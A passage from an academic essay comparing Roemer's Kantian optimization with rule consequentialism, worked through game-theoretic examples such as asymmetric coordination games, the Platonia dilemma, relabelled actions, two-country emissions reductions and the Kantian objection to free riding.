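Selfish Kantian optimizers and rule consequentialists also differ when the players' positions are unequal. Consider a game in which both players want to match each other but prefer to match on different actions:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
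| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 would like both to choose A, and player 2 would like both to choose B. No common action is best for both, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. If each chooses the action she would like both to choose, they fail to match and get nothing. Letting them randomize with a common probability doesn't help, because player 1 would still want A for certain and player 2 would still want B for certain. In *How we cooperate*, Roemer (2018) uses simple Kantian equilibrium only for symmetric games.

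A rule utilitarian chooses A because its total is 6, against 4 for B. A rule consequentialist who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible chooses B, because its lowest payoff is 2 instead of 1. Other rule consequentialists count everyone's welfare but give extra weight to the worse off. If the lower payoff counts five times as much as the higher one, A scores 10 and B scores 12, so they choose B. If it counts less than three times as much, they choose A. Rule consequentialists therefore disagree about this game, but each of their standards recommends the same action to both players. Kantian optimization recommends A to one player and B to the other, because each judges by her own payoff.

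The players could agree if they became impartial. Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism by imagining people who choose without knowing which of them they will be. If each player had an equal chance of being player 1 or player 2, each player's expected payoff would be 3 from A and 2 from B, so both would choose A. But Roemer's definition does not require players to ignore who they are.

For a similar game, Istrate suggests that the players toss a coin and both follow the result. In this game they would get 3.5 and 1.5 on average. That may be a fair compromise, but player 1 would still prefer A every time, and player 2 would prefer B. They would therefore need some idea of fairness to settle on the coin.

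Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium often exists in unequal games, but it is not impartial either. In Grillo's example with incomes of 1 and 3, the two people give 2 in total at the equilibrium, and their payoffs are 1 and 3. If their contributions add up to $G$, their payoffs add up to $G(4 - G)$, which is largest when $G = 2$. The equilibrium therefore reaches the highest possible total, but it is not the only way to do so. If the poorer person gave nothing and the richer gave 2, the total would be the same and each would have a payoff of 2.

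A rule utilitarian considers these two outcomes equally good, but anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off prefers the one in which both get 2. That outcome fails Roemer's test because the poorer person gives nothing and would like both contributions scaled up.

### When others do not cooperate

Rule consequentialists and Kantian optimizers share a problem, because both choose by imagining widespread cooperation but have to act in a world where other people may not cooperate. If a selfish Kantian optimizer is the only one to give in the ten-person game, she does badly by her own standard, since she ends up with 3 instead of 10. But the other nine have 13 each, so the group's total rises from 100 to 120, and a utilitarian who gave alone would have done well by the utilitarian standard.

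A utilitarian faces a harder choice if cooperation works only when enough people take part. Suppose the organizer triples the pot only if it reaches 90 units, and otherwise keeps the money. If all ten people give everything, each still ends up with 30, so both the rule of giving everything and the simple Kantian test still seem to require it. But if the other nine give nothing, the tenth loses ten units and helps nobody in the group. Critics of rule consequentialism call this the ideal-world objection, which says that a rule chosen for a world where people accept it can do harm in a world where they don't.

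They also raise two related objections. If rule consequentialists obey the rule in such a case without giving a reason, they seem to worship rules. If their reason is that the rule has good results, they seem incoherent, because breaking it here would be better. The usual reply to the charge of incoherence is that rule consequentialism does not require anyone to maximize the good in every act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule consequentialist's basic aim can be to act in a way that is impartially defensible, and she may think this means following rules that people can justify impartially.

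A Kantian optimizer faces a similar question, since she could have had 37 by keeping her units while the other nine gave theirs. Maniquet describes Kantian optimizers as people who keep selfish goals but take only the advantages that everyone could take at once. That gives her a reason not to take the 37. This reason is convincing in a symmetric game, where the others would make the same choice on the same grounds. In the game with actions A and B, though, player 1 cannot defend A to player 2 by saying she would like them both to choose it.

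#### Planning for incomplete acceptance

To account for people who don't cooperate, many rule consequentialists no longer assume that everyone accepts the code. If everyone accepted and obeyed it, nobody would need rules about punishment, and teaching them would be a waste. Brad Hooker therefore evaluates codes by supposing that 90 per cent of people accept them. Michael Ridge proposes evaluating them at every level of acceptance, and Hooker and Fletcher continue the debate between these two approaches in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*. In *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions*, Tobia (2018) also lists a version that keeps the level at 100 per cent.

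The level of acceptance can change the verdict. In the game where the pot has to reach a minimum, the group has 100 units in total if nobody gives anything. The table shows the group's total under the rule "give everything", assuming that people who reject the rule give nothing. The last column is the average total over all levels of acceptance, from nobody to everybody, weighted equally.

| Pot must reach | All ten accept | Nine accept | Average of all levels |
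|---|---|---|---|
| **90 units** | 300 | 280 | 102 |
| **100 units** | 300 | 10 | 77 |

If 90 units are enough, giving comes out ahead under all three methods, though only narrowly under the average. If the pot needs all 100 units, the rule is better than keeping everything only when all ten accept it. Harsanyi's voting example has the same weakness. If only 900 of his 1,000 voters accept the rule and the others stay at home, the measure fails and the 900 have wasted their time. The philosopher Holly Smith points out that the results also depend on what those who don't accept the rule do. If the other 100 voted for reasons of their own, the measure would pass.

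A Kantian optimizer can make a similar change. She can suppose that only $k$ people, including herself, take the action, while the others give nothing. In the original ten-person game, where there is no minimum, her payoff is then

$$10 + (0.3k - 1)x.$$

She should give everything if $k$ is at least 4 and nothing if $k$ is 3 or less. She has to include herself among the $k$ people. Otherwise, like a free rider, she would prefer that the other nine give while she keeps her units. With this change, she asks what she would like a group of cooperators to do, whereas Roemer's definition requires her to ask what she would like everyone to do.

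Maniquet considers the same change and rejects it as a reading of the categorical imperative. If four of the ten donors in the first version of the charity example are Kantian optimizers and the other six give nothing, the four give 10 each and the charity raises 40. He argues that the four have no reason to make up for the other six, because they will the law that everyone should give 10, not the law that moral people should give 25.

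He says that if the law covered only the moral people, the charity would raise the full amount however few of them there were. But this is false for, say, a group of three who each value a unit received by the charity at 0.3. They would give nothing, because if each gave one unit, each would gain only 0.9 in return.

Maniquet thinks successful charities are better explained by moral agents who want the worst-off people to do as well as possible, and who keep giving while the people the charity helps are still the worst off. Four such agents could raise the whole 100 by giving 25 each. He adds that a small group of Harsanyi's rule utilitarians might fail to raise enough, as Kantian optimizers can, because they too choose their contributions for a world in which everyone takes part.

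#### Exceptions for disasters

Rule consequentialists usually add a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. This answers the charge of rule worship in the worst cases. It does not turn the theory into act consequentialism, because it does not allow people to break a promise whenever doing so would produce slightly more good. But the line between a bad result and a disaster is hard to draw. Woollard (2022) argues in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that the theory can accept some vagueness here.

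The rule does little to help the person who wastes ten units in the game with a minimum, because her loss is hardly a disaster. She would do better with a conditional rule such as "give everything if enough others will". If people know what the others will do, this rule leads them to cooperate when cooperation works and to keep their units when it doesn't.

The simple Kantian test gives no reason to prefer the conditional rule. If all ten people started out willing to cooperate and followed "give everything", they would all give and each would have 30. The result would be the same if they all followed the conditional rule, because its condition would always be met. The two rules lead to different results only when some people don't cooperate, and the test leaves out such cases. Rule consequentialists who assumed full compliance had the same problem with punishment. Roemer's conditional Kantians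 do take such cases into account, but before they ask the Kantian question.

### Measuring cooperation from the Nash level

The multiplicative version can protect a Kantian from free riders in another way. Sloev and Lianos show that this protection depends on the point from which she measures contributions. In their two-person game, even a Nash optimizer contributes something. Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of both contributions minus half the square of her own. A Nash optimizer then gives 1, and if both players give 1, each gets a payoff of 1.5. Two Kantians can reach the efficient outcome, in which each gives 2 and gets a payoff of 2.

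In the standard test, the Kantian imagines scaling both players' whole contributions up or down. When she meets a Nash optimizer who gives 1, she ends up giving about 1.62, because at that amount she doesn't want to scale both contributions up or down.

In the other test, she regards only the part of a contribution above 1 as cooperation, and imagines scaling that part. The Nash optimizer gives nothing above 1, and any multiple of nothing is still nothing. So when the Kantian imagines scaling both players' extra contributions, only her own changes. She is then asking the same question as a Nash optimizer, and she gives 1. These are the payoffs in the example:

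| Players | Scaling the whole contribution | Scaling the part above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Kantians** | 2 each | 2 each |
| **Kantian and Nash optimizer** | 1.31 and 2.12 | 1.5 each |
| **Two Nash optimizers** | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

A Kantian who uses the second test never does worse than a Nash optimizer in her place would, and does better when she meets another Kantian. Sloev and Lianos conclude that Kantian behaviour could therefore survive in a population that also contains Nash optimizers. They assume that two Kantians will settle on the efficient equilibrium, although the outcome in which each gives 1 also passes the test. They leave open how people would choose the point from which to measure.

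In the ten-person game, Nash optimizers give nothing, so measuring from zero is the same as measuring from the Nash contribution. A multiplicative Kantian among nine people who give nothing is already protected, because when she imagines scaling everyone's contribution, only her own changes, and she does best by giving nothing.

A rule utilitarian would instead choose between the two tests by comparing total payoffs. In the example with two players, the Kantian and the Nash optimizer have a total payoff of about 3.43 if the Kantian scales whole contributions, but only 3 if she scales the part above 1. With the mix of people held fixed, a rule utilitarian therefore prefers the first test, even though it lets the Nash optimizer exploit the Kantian. Someone who wanted to help the worst-off player would prefer the second. A rule utilitarian might also prefer the second if protection from free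 riders led more people to become Kantians, because each new pair of Kantians would have a total payoff of 4.

### Choosing a Kantian procedure for its results

Economists make a similar comparison when they recommend one version of Kantian optimization over another for its efficient results, as Roemer does for his hunters and fishers. Maniquet goes further and designs a version for workers who pay different tax rates. If one worker pays 20 per cent on extra earnings and another pays 40 per cent, the first imagines that for every extra hour she works, the other will work an extra half hour. The hour and the half hour then bring in the same extra tax. He shows that people who follow this rule work the efficient amount even though they pay tax.

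Economists who choose a procedure in this way evaluate a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it, as rule consequentialists do. But these economists usually ask only whether the result is Pareto efficient. In the game with actions A and B, both (5, 1) and (2, 2) are efficient, so a rule consequentialist would need a further standard to decide which is better. Maniquet also asks whether a society would do better to teach Kantian optimization to everyone or concern for the worst off to a few. To answer that, the society would have to compare the resources needed to teach each and the results, and decide how to weigh one person's gains against another's.

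## What is being universalized: an action, a maxim or a description?

In the symposium on Roemer's book, Braham and van Hees pointed out that his theory selects actions, whereas Kant's categorical imperative governs maxims. Roemer replied, "I presume this is correct," and admitted that he had been unclear about whether Kantian optimization is a rational way to act, at least in some situations, or a moral one.

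The concession matters because a maxim, unlike a bare action, includes the circumstances in which a person acts and her end. The end can decide whether she passes Kant's test, as it did for the two players who put nothing into the pot for different reasons. The circumstances matter because people following the same maxim may have to do different things, and in some situations they can succeed only if they do.

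### A prize for a single applicant

The Platonia dilemma, a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a situation of this kind. Twenty people can each win a prize by sending in their name, but only if nobody else does. Nobody wins if all of them apply or if none of them does, so a Kantian optimizer who compares these two outcomes finds them equally bad.

Istrate shows that she can do better by randomizing. If everyone applies with probability $p$, each person's chance of winning is

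$$p(1-p)^{19},$$

which is highest at $p = 1/20$. Each person then has a 1.9 per cent chance, and someone wins about 38 per cent of the time. Otherwise nobody applies (36 per cent) or several people do (26 per cent).

A rule that selects one applicant always produces a winner. For example, the person whose name comes first in the alphabet could apply while the others stay out. If the group draws lots to choose the applicant, each person's chance of winning rises from 1.9 to 5 per cent. All twenty follow the same rule, although only one of them applies.

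Rule consequentialists can recommend such a rule without changing their theory, because a moral code can give different people different tasks. The rule can also pass Kant's test. On Korsgaard's practical reading, the maxim "I will apply in order to win" fails, because nobody wins if everyone acts on it. "I will stay out so that someone else can win" fails too, because then nobody would apply. But all twenty people can act on "I will apply if the lot falls on me, so that one of us gets the prize" and still achieve its purpose.

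Roemer could answer that following the lottery is also an action, and that a Kantian optimizer would like everyone to take it. He says she looks for the "single strategy" she would most like all players to use, and a strategy can be a conditional plan. But once plans may mention particular people, selfish optimizers disagree again, because each would most like the plan that names her. The theory then needs a limit on which plans count as everyone doing the same thing, and Laslier and Istrate have each proposed one.

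### Choosing before the roles are known

Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, adds a first stage to the game, in which chance assigns the roles. A strategy lists what a person would do in each role, and she has to choose it before she knows her role. Laslier takes this idea of a maxim, as something that leads to different choices in different circumstances, from Braham and van Hees. If the twenty roles in the Platonia dilemma were numbered, everyone could adopt the strategy "apply in role 1 and stay out in all the others". No player would prefer a strategy that names another number, since she is equally likely to get any role.

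This repair makes a selfish player choose impartially, as the people in Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism do. If two players have equal chances of getting role 1 and role 2, and both adopt the strategy of doing $a_1$ in role 1 and $a_2$ in role 2, each has an expected payoff of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_1(a_1, a_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2(a_1, a_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the payoffs attached to the two roles. This is half the total payoff, so each would like both to adopt the strategy with the highest total, just as a rule utilitarian would. Answering Braham and van Hees's criticism in this way makes Kantian optimization more like the theory that its critics say it is.

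Laslier proves a related result for people who only partly universalize. He uses a model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in which a player gives weight $\kappa$ to the payoff she would get if everyone adopted her strategy, and the remaining weight to the payoff she expects given what others will actually do. If two such players choose before they know their roles, any strategy they both settle on is also a Nash equilibrium between two altruists who know their roles and give each other's payoff a weight of $\kappa$.

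To see why, imagine that a player changes only what she would do in role 1. If she gets that role, she counts the full effect on its payoff. If she gets role 2, the other player is in role 1, and she imagines him making the same change. She gives his imagined change a weight of $\kappa$, so the effect on role 2's payoff counts $\kappa$ times as much as the effect on role 1's.

The converse does not hold. In one of Laslier's examples, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets 0. Altruists can sustain cooperation if each gives the other's payoff a weight of at least 1/4, but universalizers need a $\kappa$ of at least 1/3. If the other player cooperates, an altruist with a weight of 0.3 values cooperating at 2.6 and defecting at 2.5. A universalizer with a $\kappa$ of 0.3 can also consider defecting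 in both roles, which she values at 2.05, compared with 2 for cooperating in both.

Laslier first compares his approach with Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism, but later says that a mild form of act utilitarianism might be a better description. Harsanyi imagined a society choosing its moral code together, whereas Laslier's players choose separately. His strategies also leave out part of what Kant meant by a maxim, because they specify what a person will do in each role but not what she hopes to achieve by it.

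### Running the same program

Istrate's repair is to universalize a program. All players run the same one, but it can use random numbers that they share and, to a limited extent, each player's own identifying number. In the Platonia dilemma, each of the twenty players picks a random number from 0 to 19 and tells it to the others. Everyone adds up the numbers and divides the total by 20, and the player whose identifying number matches the remainder applies (number 20 counts as 0). Exactly one player always applies, and each has the same 5 per cent chance of being that player.

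The gain can be just as large with two players. Istrate describes a game in which players who take the same action get 10 each or 6 each, depending on the action. If they take different actions, one gets 100 and the other gets 200. If they randomize separately with the same probability, they can get at most about 79 each on average. A program that uses a shared coin to decide who takes which action gives them 150 each on average.

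Istrate has to restrict how programs use the players' identifying numbers. Otherwise, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could both run the program "cooperate if you are player 1 and defect if you are player 2". Player 1 would then get nothing and player 2 would get 3. Istrate doubts that such an outcome deserves to be called Kantian, so his definition admits only programs that treat the players as interchangeable, in games that are symmetric in the ways that matter.

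Even this doesn't settle what makes two programs the same. They might need identical text, or it might be enough that they always do the same thing. Istrate admits that his equilibria are sensitive to such choices. He also notes that his definition doesn't apply when players have different actions to choose from, because it is then unclear what it would mean to "take the same course of action".

### How relabelling changes the answer

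The same difficulty already arises with single actions. Istrate discusses a game, which he takes from Roemer, about two people who want to spend an evening together but have different tastes. In this version player 1 prefers a film and player 2 prefers a concert:

| | Player 2 goes to the concert | Player 2 goes to the film |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes to the concert** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 goes to the film** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

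If "the same action" means going to the same place, the players disagree about the best common action, as they did in the game with actions A and B, and there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. But we could label the actions "go to my favourite" and "go to the other person's favourite". Choosing the same action then means spending the evening apart, and each player gets 1 if both go to their own favourites and 0 if both go to the other's. Leaving randomization aside, the simple Kantian equilibrium is now for each to go alone to the event they like, even though either evening together would be better for both.

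This relabelling doesn't change the Nash equilibria. With either set of labels, both players going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the film. A Nash optimizer considers changing only her own action, so the labels don't matter to her. A Kantian optimizer, however, has to know which of the other player's actions corresponds to hers.

Sher made the general point in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020). *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) summarizes his exchange with Roemer. Sher argued that people's preferences alone do not determine a Kantian equilibrium, and that the theory also needs a way of measuring actions that is morally better than others. Roemer accepted that the equilibria depend on the description of actions but did not regard this as merely a defect. He thought cooperators have to find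 the relevant symmetry in their situation, so the way they describe their actions is part of the theory's moral content.

Roemer himself relabels player 2's actions in the game about the evening out, so that each player going to their own favourite counts as the same action. Istrate calls this ad hoc, because both players would prefer either evening together. The new labels do reflect a symmetry between the players, but acting on it leaves both worse off than they need to be.

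### Two countries that reduce emissions

Sloev and Lianos show that the problem also arises when both descriptions are sensible. Two countries each decide how far to reduce their emissions. Country $i$ achieves a reduction of $q_i$ by spending

$$C_i = k_i(e^{q_i} - 1),$$

with $k_1 = 1/5$ and $k_2 = 1/2$, so country 1 can reduce emissions more cheaply. Each country benefits from the total reduction but pays only for its own, and its payoff is $q_1 + q_2 - C_i$.

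At the Nash equilibrium, each country reduces emissions until one more unit of reduction would cost it 1, which is the benefit that country alone gets from the unit. Country 1 reduces its emissions by $\ln 5$ (about 1.609) and country 2 by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693).

A country that applies the multiplicative Kantian test has to decide what everyone should multiply by the same factor. Suppose it is the physical reductions. If both countries multiply these by $\lambda$, country $i$'s payoff is

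$$\lambda(q_1 + q_2) - k_i(e^{\lambda q_i} - 1).$$

For neither country to want a change, this has to be largest at $\lambda = 1$, which requires

$$q_1 + q_2 = k_i q_i e^{q_i} \quad \text{for both countries.}$$

The solution is for country 1 to reduce its emissions by 2.154 and country 2 by 1.560.

Now suppose the countries imagine multiplying their spending by the same factor. The condition becomes

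$$C_i = \frac{C_1}{k_1 + C_1} + \frac{C_2}{k_2 + C_2} \quad \text{for both countries.}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both, so they must spend the same amount, which turns out to be about 1.661 each.

The outcome with the highest total payoff also follows from these formulas, although Sloev and Lianos don't include it. An extra unit of reduction is worth 1 to each country and therefore 2 in total, so each country should continue until the next unit would cost it 2. Its reduction is then $\ln(2/k_i)$. In this table, country 1's figure comes first in each pair:

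| | Reductions | Spending | Payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 1.609, 0.693 | 0.800, 0.500 | 1.503, 1.803 | 3.306 |
| **Kantian, scaling reductions** | 2.154, 1.560 | 1.524, 1.881 | 2.190, 1.834 | 4.024 |
| **Kantian, scaling spending** | 2.231, 1.464 | 1.661, 1.661 | 2.033, 2.033 | 4.066 |
| **Highest total payoff** | 2.303, 1.386 | 1.800, 1.500 | 1.889, 2.189 | 4.078 |

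Both countries do better in either Kantian outcome than in the Nash equilibrium, but the two outcomes divide the gains differently. When the countries scale reductions, country 1 gains 0.69 and country 2 gains 0.03. When they scale spending, country 1 gains 0.53 and country 2 gains 0.23.

The countries would not settle on the first Kantian outcome if they thought in terms of spending. If both spent 1 per cent more, total reductions would rise by about 0.0167, at a cost of about 0.0152 to country 1 and about 0.0188 to country 2. Country 1 would therefore want both to spend more, and country 2 would want both to spend less.

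The reason is that the same percentage increase in spending has different physical effects in the two countries. Sloev and Lianos give a general formula for this. If each player $j$ measures her action as $f_j(q_j)$ instead of $q_j$, the condition for a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium in which everyone does something becomes

$$\sum_{j} \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial q_j} \cdot \frac{f_j(q_j)}{f_j'(q_j)} = 0 \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

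The fraction $f_j(q_j)/f_j'(q_j)$ measures how far player $j$'s physical action moves when everyone makes the same small percentage change on the new scale. It is $q_j$ with the original scale and $1 - e^{-q_j}$ with spending, and the second grows much more slowly as $q_j$ increases.

Sometimes a change of scale makes no difference. If spending were proportional to the square of the reduction, doubling everyone's reduction would be the same as quadrupling everyone's spending, so the two tests would give the same result. A change of scale also makes no difference if identical players all take the same action and all change to the same new scale, since the fraction is then the same for everyone. The problem therefore tends not to show up in examples with identical players.

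#### Why efficiency cannot settle it

Roemer often recommends one version of Kantian optimization over another because it leads to an efficient result. Efficiency can't decide between the two Kantian outcomes here, because both are Pareto efficient. A planner would choose the outcome from scaling reductions if she gave country 1's payoff a weight of 0.58 and country 2's a weight of 0.42. She would choose the outcome from scaling spending if the weights were 0.54 and 0.46. So when two countries agree on a scale, they also decide how much each country's welfare counts, although they may think they are only choosing a unit.

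In the additive version of the test, if each country imagines both reducing emissions by the same extra amount, the only equilibrium is the outcome with the highest total payoff. If each instead imagines both spending the same extra amount of money, every efficient outcome in which both contribute passes the test. So Kantian optimizers may agree with a rule utilitarian, disagree with her or get no definite answer, depending on how they describe their actions.

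A rule utilitarian doesn't have to decide whether to measure actions as reductions or as spending, because the total payoff is the same either way. But she has to compare one country's payoff with the other's. If we measured country 2's payoff in units half the size, its numbers would double, and the outcome with the highest total would change. The Kantian outcomes would not change, because each country compares only its own payoffs. Rule consequentialists who care most about the worst-off country also have to compare payoffs across countries, and with the numbers in the table they would choose the outcome in which both get 2.033.

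Roemer's reply to Sher is therefore reasonable but incomplete. People who already share a custom, such as giving the same percentage of their income, know what "doing the same" means, and his theory can describe how they cooperate. But the two countries have no such custom. One can define a fair share as an equal percentage cut in emissions and the other as an equal percentage rise in spending, and Roemer's test doesn't show which is right. They would need a principle of fairness to decide, and much of the moral guidance that Roemer attributes to Kantian optimization would then come from that principle.

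### Kant's difficulty with maxims

Kantians also have to choose among descriptions. In *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types*, Kahn imagines several people who make lying promises. Kat and Mat do it to get money, Nat does it to get a laptop, and Jat does it to get someone to marry her. We could say that they all act on one maxim, to make lying promises to get what they want, or that they act on three different maxims.

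Kahn also distinguishes a type of maxim from its tokens, the particular occasions on which someone adopts it. Kat and Mat adopt the same type of maxim, but each adoption is a separate token. In *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, Kahn argues that Kant's test applies to tokens, and he attributes to Rawls the view that it applies to types. He compares this dispute with the one between act and rule utilitarians. If the test applies to types, we first learn that promises of this type are wrong and then conclude that Kat's promise is wrong, much as a rule utilitarian judges an act by a general rule.

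Kahn's argument for testing tokens of maxims starts from Kant's principle that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it. He imagines Leona, who sees a child struggling in a pond. She can normally run that far, but today she has given blood and would faint on the way. Kahn thinks Kant required people to be able to act at that moment, so Leona has no duty to run to the child. He argues that a test applied only to types of maxim would have to ignore such facts. It follows that the same type of maxim can be permissible for one person and wrong for another.

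Kantians have an answer to this problem, whereas Roemer has none to the similar problem with his scales. For Kant, the maxim that matters is the one a person actually acts on. Suppose someone makes a lying promise to get money and then describes her maxim as "making a lying promise on a Tuesday to a man in a green hat". If the day and the hat played no part in her reasons, this is not her maxim. People may find it hard to know their own maxims, and Mandle, in *Maxims*, says that Kant's account of them "remains obscure". Mandle understands maxims as causal laws that explain a person's actions, and he uses this to explain why our knowledge of them is limited. But if he is right, there is still a fact about which maxim she acted on, whereas there is no similar fact about whether two countries should measure their contributions in tonnes or in money.

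Kant's test also depends less on the description, because it only permits or forbids. A country could adopt the maxim of increasing its reductions by the same percentage as its partner in order to limit the damage from emissions, or a similar maxim about spending. Both countries could act on either maxim and achieve their purpose, so both maxims seem permissible, and these verdicts don't conflict. But Kantian optimization is supposed to determine how much the countries should do, and the scales of reductions and spending give incompatible answers.

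### Equal sacrifice

In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) proposes a test that doesn't depend on the labels. Two players do the same thing if they make the same sacrifice. To measure her sacrifice, a player finds the outcome that is best for her, holds the other player's action in it fixed, and works out how much she would lose by changing her own action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 does best when she defects and player 2 cooperates, which gives her 3. Cooperating instead would give her 2, so it is a sacrifice of 1. The same is true for player 2. If both make this sacrifice, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. Both therefore cooperate, whatever names we give the actions. Salonia proves that in symmetric games an action that is best by this test is also best by the simple Kantian test.

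The results are less attractive in the game about the evening out. Each player's best outcome is worth 3, and either player would sacrifice 3 by going to the other event instead. Equal sacrifice therefore requires both to give up their favourite event with the same probability. They do best under this constraint if each goes to their own favourite with probability 5/8, which gives each about 1.56. Going to either event together would give both at least 2. Salonia accepts that his test can lead to inefficient outcomes.

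He also accepts that it requires people to compare their sacrifices, but he thinks every version of universalization needs some comparison between people. Citing Sher, he says that Roemer's versions require people to compare their actions on a common numerical scale. This is true of the two countries. But if Roemer's cooperators instead have to measure each other's losses in common units of welfare, they need the kind of information that a utilitarian needs.

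Salonia's test doesn't apply directly to the two countries, because there is no limit to how much country 1 would like country 2 to reduce its emissions, so country 1 has no best outcome. But suppose that each country could reduce its emissions by at most 3, and that we extend his test to continuous quantities. Each country's best outcome would then be the one in which it makes its Nash reduction and the other reduces its emissions by 3. If each country increased its reduction by 0.693 from the Nash level, it would gain 0.693 and lose 1 from its own extra reduction, a sacrifice of about 0.307. Of all equal sacrifices, this is the one each country would most like both to make, and it leads to the highest total payoff in the table.

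Grillo instead considers people's strategies alike if, when everyone follows them, each person gains the same amount compared with the Nash equilibrium. For the two countries, this also selects the outcome with the highest total, in which each gains 0.386. The agreement is specific to this example and arises because the two countries' cost curves differ only by a shift.

Grillo objects to Salonia's proposal because each player calculates her sacrifice while holding the other's action fixed. When both act, the result may be inefficient or leave someone worse off than before. Under Grillo's own proposal, everybody gains. In his example with incomes of 1 and 3, the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium left the poorer person worse off than the Nash equilibrium did. Under his proposal, she contributes 0.1875 and the richer person contributes 1.8125. Their payoffs are 1.625 and 2.375, each 0.125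 higher than in the Nash equilibrium.

He also allows people to count strategies as alike when their gains are in some other fixed proportion, which spares them from comparing one person's welfare with another's. But he shows that people can then reach any efficient outcome that is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium, if they agree to count the corresponding proportion as treating everyone alike. They could justify either of the two Kantian outcomes for the countries this way. Universalizing would help people carry out an agreement about shares, but they would have to reach the agreement in some other way.

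### Choosing a scale for profit

A player who is free to choose the description might choose one that benefits her. *Moral Geometry* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies a Kantian player who faces a Nash optimizer. Before they act, the Kantian publicly commits to a scale for measuring both players' actions. She then applies the multiplicative test on that scale. Her choice of scale doesn't alter either player's payoffs or available actions, but it changes what she counts as both players changing their actions by the same proportion.

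In their first example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the firms' total output. If both are Nash optimizers, they produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. A Kantian firm that uses the ordinary scale would like to shrink or expand everyone's output until the total is 6. But if it produces $x$ units, the Nash firm produces $6 - x/2$, which brings the total to $6 + x/2$. The total exceeds 6 whenever the Kantian firm produces anything, so it ends up producing nothing and the other firm earns 36. By choosing a suitable scale, the Kantian firm can raise its profit as close to 16 as it likes, but it can't reach or exceed that amount.

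If firms compete by setting prices, a Kantian firm can earn more than it would if both firms were Nash optimizers. In the numerical example, two Nash optimizers earn about 44.44 each, and a Kantian firm on the ordinary scale earns 42.86 because it sets too high a price. With a different scale it can earn about 44.64, the same as if it set its price first and the other firm responded. That scale is odd, however, because at the resulting prices a 1 per cent increase in the other firm's price has to count as "the same" as a 3.8 per cent increase in the Kantian firm's own price.

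The examples differ because the Nash optimizer responds differently in each. When one firm produces more, the other produces less, so a firm can't use its scale to move its rival in a profitable direction while still raising and lowering both outputs together. But when one firm raises its price, the other does too, and both can benefit.

This does not refute Roemer's reply to Sher, since Roemer was thinking of people who look for a symmetry they can all recognize. The Nash optimizer in this model never agrees that 1 per cent of his price is the same as 3.8 per cent of hers. But Roemer's formal test begins only after someone has chosen the scale, so a firm that chose it for profit passes just as one that chose it in good faith does. In Kant's test, the firm's purpose in choosing the scale would be part of its maxim.

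## Can Kantian optimization be defended as a reading of the formula of universal law?

In his 2015 paper, Roemer writes that a person who asks which action she would most like everyone to take is "applying the categorical imperative of Kant". The best evidence for this claim is that she won't free-ride. Kant's formula also seems to forbid free riding, apparently for the same reason.

### Making an exception of oneself

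As an argument, the defence runs like this:

1. A free rider wants the benefit that other people's cooperation produces.
2. If everyone rode free, that benefit would not exist.
3. So she cannot will that everyone ride free without giving up something she wants.
4. Kant's formula forbids acting on a maxim that one cannot will as a universal law.
5. A Kantian optimizer refuses to free-ride because she would not like everyone to do it.
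6. Her test is therefore Kant's test.

Wieland (2024), in *Cooperation – Kantian-Style*, supports the first four steps, using the example of saving energy. He thinks people who want a sustainable planet but leave saving energy to others make an unfair exception of themselves.

*Kantian Free Riding* (2024) works through a similar case. A thousand fishers agree to clean a polluted lake so that the fish survive. One of them reasons that if enough of the others clean it, the fish will live without his help, and if too few do, the fish will die anyway. His effort would be wasted either way, so he stays at home. He doesn't intend to exploit anyone. He wants to avoid wasted effort, but he wants a healthy lake far more. If everyone stayed at home, he would avoid the effort but lose his living, so he relies on the others not to do what he does.

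This version is harder to evade than the simpler one. Under the simpler version, a player in the public-good game could say that she only wanted to keep her ten units, which she can do even if everyone withholds. Wieland applies the test to every interest she has in the matter, whether or not she mentions it. If a fisher says he only wants a day off, the test still counts his interest in the lake he depends on.

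The argument doesn't apply to people who really have no such interest. Wieland says that universalizability gives us reasons to cooperate as long as we prefer collective success. A fisher who can earn his living elsewhere and doesn't care about the lake can will that everyone stay at home instead of cleaning it. Wieland thinks he must still help, for the sake of the others. A selfish Kantian optimizer in his position would also stay at home, and Roemer's theory gives him no other reason to help.

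#### Free riding and tennis

Defenders of the argument must also explain why some exceptions are innocent. Someone who plays tennis on Sunday morning to avoid crowded courts does nothing wrong, even though the plan, like that of the commuter who takes the empty train, would fail if everyone did the same. In a passage that Wieland quotes, Allen Wood concludes that any plausible objection to free riding presupposes a duty that everyone is supposed to obey. If Wood is right, Kant's test adds nothing to the objection.

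Thomas Pogge tried to separate the cases by asking us to imagine that everyone feels morally free to do the action, and that those who would then want to do it go ahead. Most people would still prefer to do something else on Sunday morning, but many fishers would stop cleaning the lake. Wieland objects that we can hardly know what people would do in a world so unlike ours.

His own answer is that the tennis player cares what other people prefer. If many of them also wanted to play on Sunday morning, she would come at another time, whereas the fisher stays at home whether or not the others would like to. This answer also gives Kantians a reason to treat the commuter on the empty train differently from the free rider who withholds only when enough other people are giving.

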